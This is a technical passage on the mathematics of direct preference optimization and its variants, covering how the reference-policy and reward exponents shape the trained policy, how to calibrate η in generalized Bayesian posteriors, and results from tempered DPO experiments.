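Strong transitivity is a weaker assumption than the Bradley-Terry model and may be common. Chen, He and colleagues built preference matrices for sets of four responses from NVIDIA's HelpSteer ratings, and kept 4,924 that were strongly transitive and 118 that had no consistent order. They computed the preferences from attribute scores instead of asking raters repeatedly, so the proportions are only a rough guide. Even with strong transitivity, μ can change the size of the gaps between scores, which the reward power then magnifies.

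If the model generates its own comparison pairs, μ changes with the policy. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 80/20, and the model is retrained repeatedly with a fixed uniform reference. Giving each response a third of the probability is a stable solution only if β is large enough. Chen, He and colleagues derive a stability condition that puts the threshold for this example at about 0.69 when all pairs come from the current policy, and at half that when half of them do. Below the threshold, the policy keeps cycling among the responses. With unequal coefficients and the same reference, the threshold applies to a, and b has no effect. DPO's usual β is well below 0.69, but the analysis assumes that every round of training reaches its optimum.

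### When winners and losers have different sources

Many datasets contain preferred responses from a strong model and rejected ones from a weaker model. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, describe such data with two distributions, π_w for preferred responses and π_l for rejected ones. Their Theorem 4.3 gives the DPO optimum as

π_DPO(y) ∝ (π_w(y)/π_l(y))^(1/β) · π_ref(y).

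The theorem assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from π_w and π_l. The pair "A preferred, B rejected" then appears with frequency π_w(A) · π_l(B), and the reverse with frequency π_w(B) · π_l(A). The odds for A are therefore

[π_w(A)/π_l(A)] / [π_w(B)/π_l(B)],

which is the Bradley-Terry model with reward log(π_w/π_l). With unequal coefficients, the target becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(b/a) · (π_w(y)/π_l(y))^(1/a).

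Pan and colleagues say that their result does not rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption. Raters need not follow the model, but if winners and losers are independent, the recorded labels follow it anyway. If raters instead choose between two responses from the same source, independence fails unless they are indifferent. In the 80/20 example, A makes up 80% of the winners and 20% of the losers, so at β = 1 with an even reference the theorem's formula would give odds of 16 to 1 for A, when the correct odds are 4 to 1. Applying the formula here counts the preference twice, because the loser is always the response that did not win.

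Where the theorem does apply, the reference can enter the target a second time, through the data.

| Preferred responses from | Rejected responses from | Power of π_ref in the target | Power at a = b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | A third model | b/a | 1 |
| Another model | π_ref | (b − 1)/a | −9 |
| π_ref | Another model | (b + 1)/a | 11 |

The second row describes a common recipe, in which the current model's own output serves as the rejected response. At a = b = 1 the reference's two contributions cancel and the target is π_w, as Pan and colleagues point out. At the usual β they are far from cancelling. Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, and A has a probability of 10% under π_ref and 20% under π_w. The DPO target at β = 0.1 gives A 99.7%, because A is twice as common among the winners as under π_ref, even though 80% of the winners are B. Setting b to 0 changes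 the power of π_ref from −9 to −10, so the target still depends on the reference, and A rises to 99.97%.

When raters label pairs of responses that were both sampled from π_ref, π_ref does not affect s through the data as long as the Bradley-Terry model holds. If the model fails, π_ref takes the role of μ in the previous subsection and affects s through the average win rates. Lowering b does not change this influence either.

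Pan and colleagues also consider a version where the preferred responses stay fixed and the current policy keeps generating the rejected ones. They find that this is close to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. The general formula agrees. Setting π_l equal to the policy itself and solving for a policy that no longer changes gives

π ∝ π_w^(1/(1+a)) · π_ref^(b/(1+a)).

At a = b = 0.1, the powers are 0.91 and 0.09. Response A from the example ends up at 19%, close to its share among the winners and far below 99.7%. Refreshing the rejected responses therefore removes most of the exaggeration that a small β causes when those responses stay fixed.

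Pan and colleagues found in their experiments that better preferred responses consistently improved the trained model, while the quality of the rejected responses made little difference. The formula alone does not predict this, because it treats π_w and π_l symmetrically. They suggest that rejected distributions often differ mainly where π_w is small, and there the ratio is close to zero whichever rejected distribution is used.

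### A policy that cannot fit the preferences

A restricted policy can misfit even perfect Bradley-Terry data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows that DPO then converges to the closest fit the policy can express, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often.

The paper's three-response example, mentioned earlier for its average reward, is small enough to solve by hand. The true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, the reference is uniform, and the policy has one parameter θ:

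π_θ = (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1)/Z.

Raising θ makes y₁ more likely and y₂ less likely. The three kinds of pair then ask for different values of βθ:

- y₁ against y₃ has a true reward difference of 1 and asks for βθ = 1.
- y₂ against y₃ has a difference of 2 and asks for βθ = −2.
- y₁ against y₂ has a difference of −1 and asks for 2βθ = −1, so βθ = −0.5.

If the dataset consists almost entirely of comparisons between y₁ and y₃, DPO sets βθ close to 1. Raters correctly prefer y₁ to y₃, but this policy can fit that preference only by making y₂, the best response, less likely. If the other two pairs appear equally often, the reversal begins once comparisons between y₁ and y₃ are about 3.6 times as common as comparisons for each other pair. The table gives the results at β = 1.

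| Method | βθ | y₁ | y₂ (best) | y₃ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, almost only y₁ against y₃ | 1 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.00 | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

The paper uses a linear approximation to prove the reversal for large β. In this example the log-probability differences are exactly linear in θ, so the reversal happens at every β. The coefficients a and b cannot prevent it. In the general loss, the fit determines the product aθ, and b drops out because the reference is uniform. Lowering a to 0.1 multiplies θ by ten, and the policy then produces y₁ more than 99.9% of the time.

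The same algebra applies to any policy whose log-probabilities are linear in its parameters, apart from the normalizing constant, if the reference belongs to the same family. The optimum is then π_ref^(b/a) · exp(s/a), normalized, where s is the best reward the family can express. Real networks behave this way only very close to the reference.

#### The proposed repair

AuxDPO, the paper's remedy, adds a trainable offset δ(y) to each response's implicit reward. Unrestricted offsets could explain all the labels and leave the policy with nothing to learn. The method therefore allows only offsets that would not change the first step of RLHF if someone added them to the reward:

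Σ_y π_ref(y) · δ(y) · ∇log π_ref(y) = 0.

In the example, the gradients at θ = 0 are 1, −1 and 0, so y₁ and y₂ must have the same offset. With an offset of d for both and 0 for y₃, the fit requires βθ + d = 1 and −βθ + d = 2, which gives d = 1.5 and βθ = −0.5. This solution matches all three preferences exactly, so the pair counts no longer matter, and θ has the right sign.

For large β, this is also the RLHF solution. At β = 1, it gives the best response a probability of 51% and has an average reward of 1.20, which is higher than in either DPO run. The reward is lower than RLHF's 1.42 because the constraint uses only the gradients at the reference policy.

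Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro exam questions correctly before training on UltraFeedback preferences, 27.1% after training with DPO, and 39.3% after training with AuxDPO. Whether the theory explains this gain is unclear. A language model has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so the responses' gradients are probably linearly independent, in which case only offsets of zero satisfy the constraint exactly. In practice, AuxDPO uses a penalty instead of a strict constraint, and the improvement may depend on how loosely the penalty enforces the constraint.

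### A small β and a restricted policy

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with a restricted policy and a reward of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. For an unrestricted policy, lowering β doesn't reduce the variety of valid answers, because the target approaches the base model conditioned on validity.

The trade-off is different when the policy cannot represent this distribution. The KL-regularized objective is higher for one policy than for another if the first policy's advantage in validity exceeds β times its extra divergence from the base model. As β shrinks, even a tiny advantage in validity outweighs the extra divergence. A token-by-token model can easily reach full validity by memorizing one valid answer, but it may be unable to reproduce the whole valid set in the right proportions.

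Dymetman's test case uses sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, which makes 9 of the 27 sequences valid, and the base model produces a valid one about 35% of the time. The restricted policy's choice of last token depends only on the middle token, so it cannot directly enforce the match. At β = 0.2, the trained policy gave 97% of its probability to three sequences, each a single token repeated. At β = 0.1, it gave 97% to just one. By contrast, the base model conditioned on validity gives about half its probability to the six valid sequences that are not a single token repeated.

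The restriction explains only part of this collapse. To produce only valid sequences, the policy must always pair each middle token with the same first token, so it can give positive probability to at most three sequences. Spreading probability over three such sequences in proportion to their base-model probabilities is just as valid as repeating one, and it has a lower divergence. The best restricted policy at a small β therefore keeps three sequences, and the fall from three to one must come from the optimizer. This fits Dymetman's other finding that gradient ascent at small β collapsed even when the policy class contained the ideal distribution.

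Dymetman calls the link between small β and collapse a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. The more varied alternative is not obviously better either, because the restricted policy with the smallest forward divergence from the valid set produced valid sequences only 39% of the time.

Raising *a* alone would directly reward variety but reduce validity somewhat. The result does not automatically apply to DPO, because minimizing a pairwise loss does not maximize the KL-regularized objective when the policy is restricted.

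### One label per pair

Many preference datasets contain two responses per prompt and a single label. The observed preference is then 100%, whatever share of the population would agree. The loss −log σ(m) keeps falling as the margin m grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. An unrestricted policy approaches the lowest possible loss only as the rejected response's probability goes to zero relative to the preferred one's.

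The reference has no influence on this limit. For one pair, the policy's log-odds are

(m + b · g)/a,

where g is the reference's log-odds for the preferred response. If m goes to infinity, b · g is a finite correction to an infinite quantity. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used this argument to motivate IPO. For an 80/20 preference with one label, the limit is a policy that always picks A in 80% of datasets and always picks B in the other 20%. A few more labels per pair do not solve the problem, since five raters drawn from an 80/20 population agree unanimously about a third of the time.

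The preferred response need not become likely either. Yang and colleagues cite Fisch and colleagues' finding that DPO's implicit rewards tend toward infinity, and that even preferred responses often end up with near-zero probability. Suppose training lowers the probability of the preferred response from 10% to 0.1% and that of the rejected one from 10% to 10⁻¹². At β = 0.1, the margin rises from 0 to 2.07 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.12, even though nearly all the probability is now on responses that nobody compared.

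#### What IPO changes

IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. With separate coefficients, the loss for one triple is

( a · [log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)] − b · [log π_ref(y_w) − log π_ref(y_l)] − 1/2 )².

If a share p of labels favours A, the best margin for that pair is p − 1/2. A single label gives a margin of 0.5, and an 80/20 split gives 0.3. Both margins are finite, so the reference policy is still raised to the power b/a.

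The drawback is that the evidence is capped. A unanimous preference counts for 0.5 whether one rater or a thousand expressed it, and if the only label is mistaken, it counts for 0.5 in the wrong direction. If a response's log-probability under the reference is 50 lower than the alternative's, even a unanimous preference can outweigh that gap only when b is below 0.01.

#### The interpolation criteria

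Hu and colleagues want the optimum to move from the preference shares to the reference as the regularization coefficient grows, which they call the strong interpolation criterion. Under their weak criterion, the optimum starts at the single most preferred response instead.

DPO meets the weak criterion if every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. With one label per pair it meets neither, because no finite β brings the optimum back to the reference. IPO always meets the weak criterion. EXPO, their own method, meets the strong one, and it also copes with single labels. For two responses, the version with the penalty λ · KL(π_ref ‖ π) has its optimum at

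π(A) = (p + λ · π_ref(A))/(1 + λ),

where p is the observed share of labels for A. The next table compares the optima for a reference that gives A 10%. The coefficient is β for DPO and IPO and λ for EXPO, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Loss | One label for A, coefficient 0.1 | One label for A, coefficient 1 | 80% of many labels, coefficient 0.1 | 80% of many labels, coefficient 1 |
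|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 100% | 100% | 99.999% | 31% |
| IPO | 94% | 15% | 69% | 13% |
| EXPO | 92% | 55% | 74% | 45% |

When each pair has only one label, DPO's coefficient does not affect the optimum. Setting a and b separately does not change this, because the margin at the optimum is infinite whatever their values.

#### Why practice is softer than the theory

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the reference does influence DPO-trained models, and that its influence grows with the coefficient. They attribute this influence to implicit constraints and subtle regularization during training, which Kong and colleagues analysed in 2025.

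Early stopping is the easiest of these to work out. Suppose gradient descent acts directly on the policy's log-odds for one pair, in very small steps. The margin m then obeys

m + e^m = a² · t + constant,

where t is the amount of training. Once m is large it grows only like the logarithm of t, so the infinite optimum is very far away.

Suppose a = 0.1, the reference gives the preferred response log-odds of −50, and training starts from the reference as usual. When DPO (b = 0.1) reaches a margin of 1.39, the policy's log-odds have risen to −36. The same amount of training with b = 0 raises them to −10. DPO needs about 25 times as much training to reach even odds as the loss with b = 0. Both losses have the same limit, but b makes a large difference to any run that stops before reaching it. The run with b = 0 also still depends on the reference, but only because it started there.

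In this idealized setting, every DPO pair starts at a margin of zero and reaches the same margin, m, after the same amount of training. When training stops, the policy's log-odds for each pair equal the reference's log-odds plus m/β, which is the usual target with m in place of the reward difference. The exponent on the reference policy is again 1, but the length of training determines the size of m, and raters determine only its sign.

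Shared parameters restore some information about the strength of preferences. If 100 similar prompts have one label each and 80 of the labels favour the same kind of response, a network that treats the prompts alike settles at a margin of log 4, as if one prompt had all 100 labels. The margin is then finite, so b affects the optimum. How much information is restored depends on whether the network generalizes across prompts or memorizes individual labels.

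These constraints also weaken the original case for DPO. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) prove in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that substituting the policy for the reward, the step that links DPO to RLHF, no longer strictly holds under constraints such as early stopping or weight decay. With single labels, the training procedure that keeps a DPO policy near its reference may therefore also prevent it from reaching the RLHF optimum for the stated β.

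## Calibration and the choice of temperature

Statisticians have several rules for computing η from the data. But preference data contain almost no information about a and b, and proving this takes a few lines of algebra.

Giving η a prior and updating it together with θ fails for discrete data. Every likelihood L is then at most 1, so L^η is largest at η = 0, and the joint posterior favours η = 0, which means ignoring the data. Wu and Martin point out that η is a tuning parameter with no true value to learn. Someone has to choose it for a purpose, and the rules for choosing it differ mainly in that purpose.

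### Four rules for η

We can compare the rules on the earlier example, in which a model assumes noise of variance 1 when the true variance is 4. With 100 observations and an almost flat prior, the 95% interval for the mean contains the true mean only 67% of the time, and setting η = 0.25 corrects this.

SafeBayes, the rule of Grünwald and van Ommen, looks for an η small enough that the posterior concentrates on the best parameter. It goes through the data in order and picks the η between 0 and 1 that minimizes

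Σ_i E[ −log p_θ(Y_i) ],

where the expectation is over the η-posterior for θ given the observations before Y_i. Because the expectation is outside the logarithm, each parameter value pays for its own errors. A mixture of bad regressions that predicts well only as a mixture, as in hypercompression, gets no credit for it. The cost is high, since every candidate η requires a new posterior after every observation. Zafar and Nicholls consider this infeasible when there are hundreds of observations and one fit can take hours.

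In the example, SafeBayes chooses η = 1. With a flat prior the posterior mean is the sample mean for every η, so a smaller η only adds posterior variance, which increases the loss. The rule meets its own standard here, because the ordinary posterior concentrates on the true mean, but the interval stays too narrow.

Holmes and Walker (2017), in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model*, match information instead. They choose η so that a real observation brings, on average, as much information as an observation would bring if the model were correct. Their measure of information is the squared slope of the log-likelihood, averaged over the prior:

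Δ(x) = E_prior[ (∂ log p_θ(x)/∂θ)² ].

Raising the likelihood to the power η multiplies this by η², so

η = √( average of Δ under the fitted model / average of Δ in the data ).

This takes one maximum likelihood fit and an average over the prior. But if the prior in the example has variance 100 and is centred on the true mean, η = √((1 + 100)/(4 + 100)) ≈ 0.99, because the prior variance is much larger than the difference between the noise variances. Even a prior concentrated on the true mean would give √(1/4) = 0.5, which is still too large. The formula also gives too large a value in one of Holmes and Walker's own examples, where a Poisson model, whose variance equals its mean, is fitted to counts with mean 3.33 and variance 14.44. With their prior, η is about 0.68, but correct intervals for the mean require 3.33/14.44, or about 0.23.

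Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2017), in *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap*, match the posterior to a bootstrap. Their procedure gives the observations random weights, finds the θ that minimizes the weighted loss, and repeats this many times. In large samples the resulting values of θ vary as the sandwich formula predicts. The bootstrap has no place for a prior, so they use it to set η in a posterior that has one. Matching the total precision of the two distributions gives

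η = tr(HΛ⁻¹H) / tr(H),

where H and Λ are now matrices and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With one parameter this is H/Λ, which is 0.25 in the example. Nobody has to run the bootstrap to use the formula, so it is cheap.

With several parameters, a total can hide large errors in individual ones. If H is the identity matrix and Λ has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal, the first parameter needs η = 0.25 and the second needs η = 4. The formula gives η = 2.125, which makes the first parameter's interval far too narrow.

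Syring and Martin (2015), in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions*, aim directly at coverage, meaning how often a 95% region contains the target parameter across repeated datasets. Their algorithm treats the observed data as the population and the estimate from them as the truth:

1. Draw a few hundred new datasets from the observed one, with replacement.
2. Compute the 95% region for each of them at the current η.
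3. Count how many of these regions contain the original estimate.
4. Raise η if more than 95% do, lower it if fewer do, and return to step 2 with a smaller adjustment.

Calibration took under five seconds on a desktop computer for a quantile regression with 100 observations and 200 bootstrap datasets. It can be too slow to be practical for a model with slow posterior sampling, since every step needs a posterior for every bootstrap dataset.

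| Rule | What it matches or seeks | η in the example | Coverage of the 95% interval | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | Concentration on the best parameter | 1 | 67% | One posterior per observation and candidate η |
| Holmes and Walker | Expected information per observation | 0.99 | 68% | One fit and a prior average |
| Lyddon and colleagues | Total precision of a bootstrap | 0.25 | 95% | One fit and two matrices |
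| Syring and Martin | Coverage | 0.25 | 95% | One posterior per bootstrap dataset and step |

A single η can change the width of a posterior but not its shape. Syring and Martin tested their algorithm on a Gaussian process, using a simplified likelihood that wrongly treated all pairs of observations as independent. The algorithm selected η = 0.015, and the resulting posterior matched the correct one for the mean but was somewhat too wide for the variance.

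Tamano and Tomo (2025), in *Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors*, avoid having to choose a particular η. They take posterior draws at any η and rescale their distances from the centre so that the spread matches the sandwich formula. In the example, the posterior standard deviation is 0.1/√η and the scaling factor is 2√η, so the rescaled standard deviation is 0.2 for every η. With several parameters, the factor becomes a matrix, which can also correct the posterior's shape. The calibration guarantee holds for large samples.

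### How the rules compare

Wu and Martin ran the four rules on simulated data. In the Gaussian case with a wrong variance, coverage fell for SafeBayes and for Holmes and Walker's rule as the misspecification grew, while the other two rules stayed at 95%.

A regression then separated those two. The model assumed constant noise, but the true noise depended on the first covariate. In the most severe version, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 for the lowest 5% of that covariate's values, 0.1 for the middle 90% and 1 for the highest 5%. The table shows this version and the most severe versions of two other problems, one with heavy-tailed noise and one with a wrong logistic curve.

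| Rule | Uneven noise, n = 100: average η | Coverage | Uneven noise, n = 400: average η | Coverage | Heavy tails, n = 100: coverage | Wrong curve, n = 400: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% | 97% | 24% |
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% | 97% | 29% |
| Holmes and Walker | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% | 96% | 23% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% | 81% | 24% |

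When the noise was uneven, the formula of Lyddon and colleagues moved η in the wrong direction and sharpened a posterior that was already too narrow. Summing precisions across parameters can cause this error, as in the two-parameter example. The formula also inverts a matrix estimated from few observations, which probably explains why η fell as n grew.

In the last column, the goal was to estimate the cutoff on a medical scale above which patients usually say that a treatment helped. The wrong curve put the centre of the posterior in the wrong place, and no η can correct that. At n = 100, coverage was still between 73% and 75% because the intervals were wide, but more data narrowed them around the wrong cutoff.

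Replacing the likelihood with a loss that defines the cutoff directly helped. Syring and Martin's rule then reached 96% coverage at n = 400, compared with 62% for SafeBayes. Its η was 0.23, its intervals were more than three times as long, and its point estimates were worse, with a mean squared error of 0.187 compared with 0.080. In the mildest version of the problem, its point estimates were better than SafeBayes's, so neither rule dominates.

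Wu and Martin recommend Syring and Martin's rule, but they judge mainly by coverage, which that rule tunes. They acknowledge that its success is no surprise and that nobody has formally proved that it achieves its target coverage.

### Learning η from held-out data

Lee and colleagues set aside part of the data as calibration data and score each η by how well the posterior from the remaining data predicts the calibration data. Their pooled score is the joint predictive probability of all the calibration data, and it favours a posterior that covers the best parameter. Their product score multiplies the predictive probabilities of the separate observations, and it favours good predictions. Combining either score with a prior gives a posterior for η, which is legitimate here because the calibration data were not used in the fit.

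The best η in this sense depends on which training sample happens to be drawn. Their Gaussian example has a correct model, a standard Gaussian prior, a true mean of 1 and ten training observations. With unlimited calibration data, the pooled score is highest at η of about 2.5 if the training mean is 1.2, and at about 0.34 if it is 1.6. An η below 1 therefore does not prove that the model is misspecified. The best η can be 0 if the training mean is so far off that it is better to ignore the data. With the product score it can also be infinite, which means discarding the prior.

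Zafar and Nicholls needed a less compute-intensive method for a model that infers a word's sense from the words around it. For each η on a grid, they simulate datasets from the fitted model and record the share with a lower log-likelihood than the real data have at the posterior mean. They pick the smallest η at which this share exceeds 10%. This requires only one fit per candidate. The chosen η improved the Brier score, a squared-error measure of the predicted sense probabilities, on all ten test datasets. For the word "bank", five separate samples all led to η = 0.4. In one of them, the score improved from 0.189 to 0.168, although η = 0.1 would have lowered it to 0.152.

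They also reported that the check was not useful for simple linear models. Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, proves that it cannot work in some Gaussian models. If the noise variance is known and the prior is flat, the posterior mean is the least-squares estimate for every η, so the log-likelihood of the real data at that estimate does not change with η. Each simulated dataset differs from its own parameters only by noise, whose distribution does not depend on η either. The share is therefore the same for every η.

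With an unknown variance and the standard reference prior, the share does vary with η but is the same for every possible dataset, so an analyst could compute the chosen η before collecting any data. It is usually the smallest value on the grid. In Le's simulations, the resulting 90% prediction intervals contained 97% to 99% of new observations and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those at η = 1. The theorems do not cover strong priors or non-Gaussian models, so they do not affect the results on word senses.

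### Why held-out preferences cannot choose a and b

For an unrestricted policy, every combination of a and b gives an implicit reward that predicts new labels equally well, so we can't choose between combinations by training with several and comparing their predictions. The check in Le's first theorem is flat in the same way.

Take any policy π and coefficients (a, b), and let (a′, b′) be any other coefficients with a′ > 0. Define a second policy

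π′(y) ∝ π(y)^(a/a′) · π_ref(y)^((b′−b)/a′).

Its implicit reward under the new coefficients is

a′ · log π′ − b′ · log π_ref = a · log π + (b′ − b) · log π_ref − b′ · log π_ref + constant

= a · log π − b · log π_ref + constant.

The constant cancels within each pair, so π′ with (a′, b′) predicts the same preference probability as π with (a, b) for every comparison, including those outside the training data. The construction also works in reverse, so the two losses have the same minimum, and policies that reach it make the same predictions about new labels. Held-out likelihood is the same for all values of a and b, and so is the agreement between predicted preference probabilities and how often raters made each choice.

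In the 80/20 example with a 10% reference, a = b = 1 gives A a probability of 31%, while a = 0.5 and b = 1 give it 16%. Both policies imply that 80% of raters prefer A, and both have an expected held-out loss of 0.50 per label.

The proof requires a reference that gives every response positive probability, and a length cap so that π′ has a finite normalizing constant. It does not assume that the Bradley-Terry model is true or that the data are plentiful. If the training pairs leave some comparisons undetermined, the solutions for (a, b) and (a′, b′) still correspond one to one, but two training runs may reach solutions that do not correspond.

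None of the rules for η avoids this, because a and b enter only after the labels have determined the reward. In McAlinn and Takanashi's terms, the target is closer to a decision posterior than to a belief, and the labels alone do not determine how random such a decision rule should be.

### How real training breaks the tie

A restricted policy may be unable to represent π′. Close to its starting point, a network behaves roughly like

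π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(θ · φ(y)),

where φ(y) is a fixed list of features of the response and θ holds the adjustable parameters. The implicit reward is then

(a − b) · log π_ref(y) + a · θ · φ(y) + constant.

Since θ is free, it can absorb the factor a in front of it. The trained policy's predictions therefore depend only on a − b, the weight of log π_ref as an extra predictor of the labels. In DPO this weight is always zero, so even for this restricted policy, held-out likelihood gives no basis for choosing β.

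Held-out loss can choose a − b, but it can improve even when the policy doesn't change. Suppose the reference gives three responses 25%, 25% and 50%, and the policy's only parameter shifts probability between the first two. Raters are indifferent between the first two and prefer the third to either by 2 to 1. If the comparisons are balanced, nothing favours a shift in either direction, so the trained policy equals the reference for every a and b. But on pairs that include the third response, the implicit reward predicts a 50/50 split with a = b, and correctly predicts 67% with a = b + 1. Held-out loss on those pairs falls from 0.69 to 0.64.

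For a restricted policy, held-out likelihood tests whether the reference's log-probabilities help predict the labels beyond what the network's features can predict. A network with other features could reach its highest held-out likelihood at different coefficients. The test result is useful to know about a reward model, but it is not evidence about how often a policy should produce each response.

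With early stopping, held-out likelihood can depend on β because β changes the speed of training. In the earlier idealized case, where gradient descent acts directly on one pair's log-odds, the margin moves at a speed proportional to a². DPO runs with β = 0.1 and β = 0.2 therefore pass through the same margins, but the run with β = 0.1 takes four times as long. After the same amount of training, the runs have different held-out likelihoods, and if β = 0.2 does better, more steps at β = 0.1 might have done just as well. If both runs stop at the same margin, they have the same held-out likelihood but different policies, because the log-odds have moved twice as far from the reference at β = 0.1.

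### Criteria from outside the preference data

To choose a and b, one needs a requirement on the policy's own probabilities.

| Criterion | Requirement | What it constrains |
|---|---|---|
| Population shares | The policy gives each answer as often as people in a survey do | A line in the (a, b) plane for each two-answer question |
| Accuracy of answer probabilities | Answers that the policy gives with 80% probability are correct 80% of the time | a, once b is chosen |
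| Win rate | Raters prefer the policy's responses to an opponent's | An upper limit on b; a goes towards 0 |
| KL budget | KL(π ‖ π_ref) stays below a set value | β when a = b; otherwise only a region of the plane |

Changing a at constant b divides all log-odds by the same factor, so a natural way to set a is to compare answer probabilities with how often the answers are correct. If a policy assigns 99% probability to answers that are right 80% of the time, a has to rise by a factor of about 3.3 to correct this. Changing a doesn't change which answer is most probable, so whether that answer is right depends only on b.

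With an accurate reward, win rate is highest as a approaches 0, provided b is small enough for the best response to rank first. Any b below that threshold is equally good.

A KL budget works well for DPO, where a larger β always brings the target closer to the reference. With unequal coefficients, the divergence can be small only because the sharpening happens to cancel the raters' preference. In the 80/20 example with a 10% reference, b = 1 and a ≈ 0.37 give A a probability of exactly 10%, so the divergence is zero.

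If the reward is inaccurate, the best temperature can be above zero, and one can find it by checking answers against known correct ones. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, study a regression model that draws k candidate answers and selects one with probability proportional to exp(r/T). As k grows, the distribution of the selected answer approaches the DPO target with β = T. They find that, for a given k, a particular T can minimize the error, and that this T is lower when the reward is better. They also observed a best T when Llama 3 8B answered school mathematics questions and a second model scored the answers.

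A simplified version of their model, with unlimited candidates, shows which coefficient does what. Let the reference be a standard Gaussian around 0, let the correct answer be 1, and let the reward be −(y − 2)², which wrongly peaks at 2. The target with separate coefficients is a Gaussian with

mean 4/(b + 2) and variance a/(b + 2).

When a = b = T, the expected squared error is lowest at T = 1.2, where it is 0.44. It is 1 at T = 0 and approaches 2 as T grows. Separate coefficients can reduce the error further. Setting b = 2 puts the mean on the correct answer, because the reference's error and the reward's error then cancel, and lowering a towards 0 removes the remaining variance. The best T is positive only because T sets both the mean and the variance.

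### Matching a survey on one question

Suppose a survey finds that 70% of people choose answer A over answer B. The raters in the preference data split the same way, but the reference gives A only 5%. For the policy to give A 70%, the coefficients must satisfy

a · log(0.7/0.3) = b · log(0.05/0.95) + log(0.7/0.3).

Dividing by log(0.7/0.3), which is about 0.847, gives

a = 1 − 3.475 · b.

Every b from 0 up to about 0.288 has a matching value of a. The last column of the table applies the same coefficients to a second question, which has the same 70/30 split and for which the reference gives each answer 50%.

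| b | a | Reference power | A on the first question | A on the second question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.652 | 0.15 | 70% | 79% |
| 0.2 | 0.305 | 0.66 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.223 | 0.223 | 1 | 70% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 0.131 | 1.9 | 70% | 99.8% |

A single question can be fitted by a family of solutions, including ordinary DPO at β ≈ 0.223. A KL budget for the same question cannot narrow the family, because every solution gives the same two probabilities and so the same divergence, 1.50.

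The second question does narrow it down. When the raters' shares equal the survey's, the condition for any two-answer question is

(a − 1) · L = b · g,

where L is the log-odds of A among raters and g is its log-odds under the reference. All these lines pass through a = 1, b = 0, and two questions with different ratios g/L have no other solution in common.

However, the raters may not resemble the surveyed population. If M is the log-odds of A in the survey, the condition becomes L = a · M − b · g. With many questions, a developer can estimate a and b by linear regression of L on M and g, without an intercept. For example, if the preference data contain only pairs on which three independent raters agreed, L is three times M, so the regression gives a = 3 and b = 0. These values undo the effect of the filter.

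Short answers cannot show what the reference contributes to longer text. Setting b = 0 fits the survey perfectly but brings back the problems of a flat reference. The DPO solution avoids those problems but gives A 98% on the second question. Fine-tuning the reference to correct its 5% may again be better than seeking a compromise between a and b.

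## Experiments that vary the exponents

Omura and colleagues report gains from sharpening the target, and Slocum and colleagues report gains from flattening it. Both mainly use global tempering, which changes the reference power and the reward power together. Evidence on the reference power alone has to come from comparisons designed for other purposes.

### Sharpening with H-DPO

Omura and colleagues trained a supervised fine-tuned Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback, using three random seeds, b = 0.01 and a between 0.008 and 0.012. The table gives their scores on school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval), exam questions (MMLU-Pro) and instruction following (IFEval). For IFEval, they report only α up to 1. The last two columns measure variety at a sampling temperature of 1. Entropy is averaged per token, and self-BLEU measures the overlap in wording between responses to the same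 prompt, so a lower self-BLEU means more variety.

| α | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | – | – | – | – | 1.718 | 0.252 |
| 1.1 | – | – | – | – | 1.483 | 0.293 |
| 1 (DPO) | 26.40 | 28.77 | 31.83 | 59.63 | 1.323 | 0.326 |
| 0.95 | 27.77 | 30.70 | 32.37 | 60.17 | 1.223 | 0.339 |
| 0.9 | 28.83 | 29.63 | 32.30 | 60.93 | 1.113 | 0.364 |
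| 0.8 | 28.66 | 27.77 | 31.93 | 59.90 | 0.977 | 0.391 |

Variety changes in the predicted direction at every step. The accuracy gains are small, and on GSM8K they are about as large as the standard errors, which range from 1.2 to 2.3 points. The HumanEval gain at α = 0.95 is about three times its standard error, but it is the best of three settings, and at α = 0.8 the score is below DPO's. A second experiment, with Llama 3.2 1B and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, gave weaker support. At α = 0.9, the instruction-following score rose from 22.6 to 23.7, but mathematics fell from 5.0 to 4.4 and programming from 2.7 to 0.6.

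The reason the accuracies change is not obvious. In theory, global tempering preserves the order of complete responses, so a model that always gave its most probable response would score the same at every α. Omura and colleagues measured accuracy at sampling temperatures of 0 or 0.1, where the model nearly always picks the most probable next token. Picking tokens this way can miss the most probable complete response, and a sharper policy makes a miss less likely. This could explain the gains, but they could also come from how training proceeds rather than from its target.

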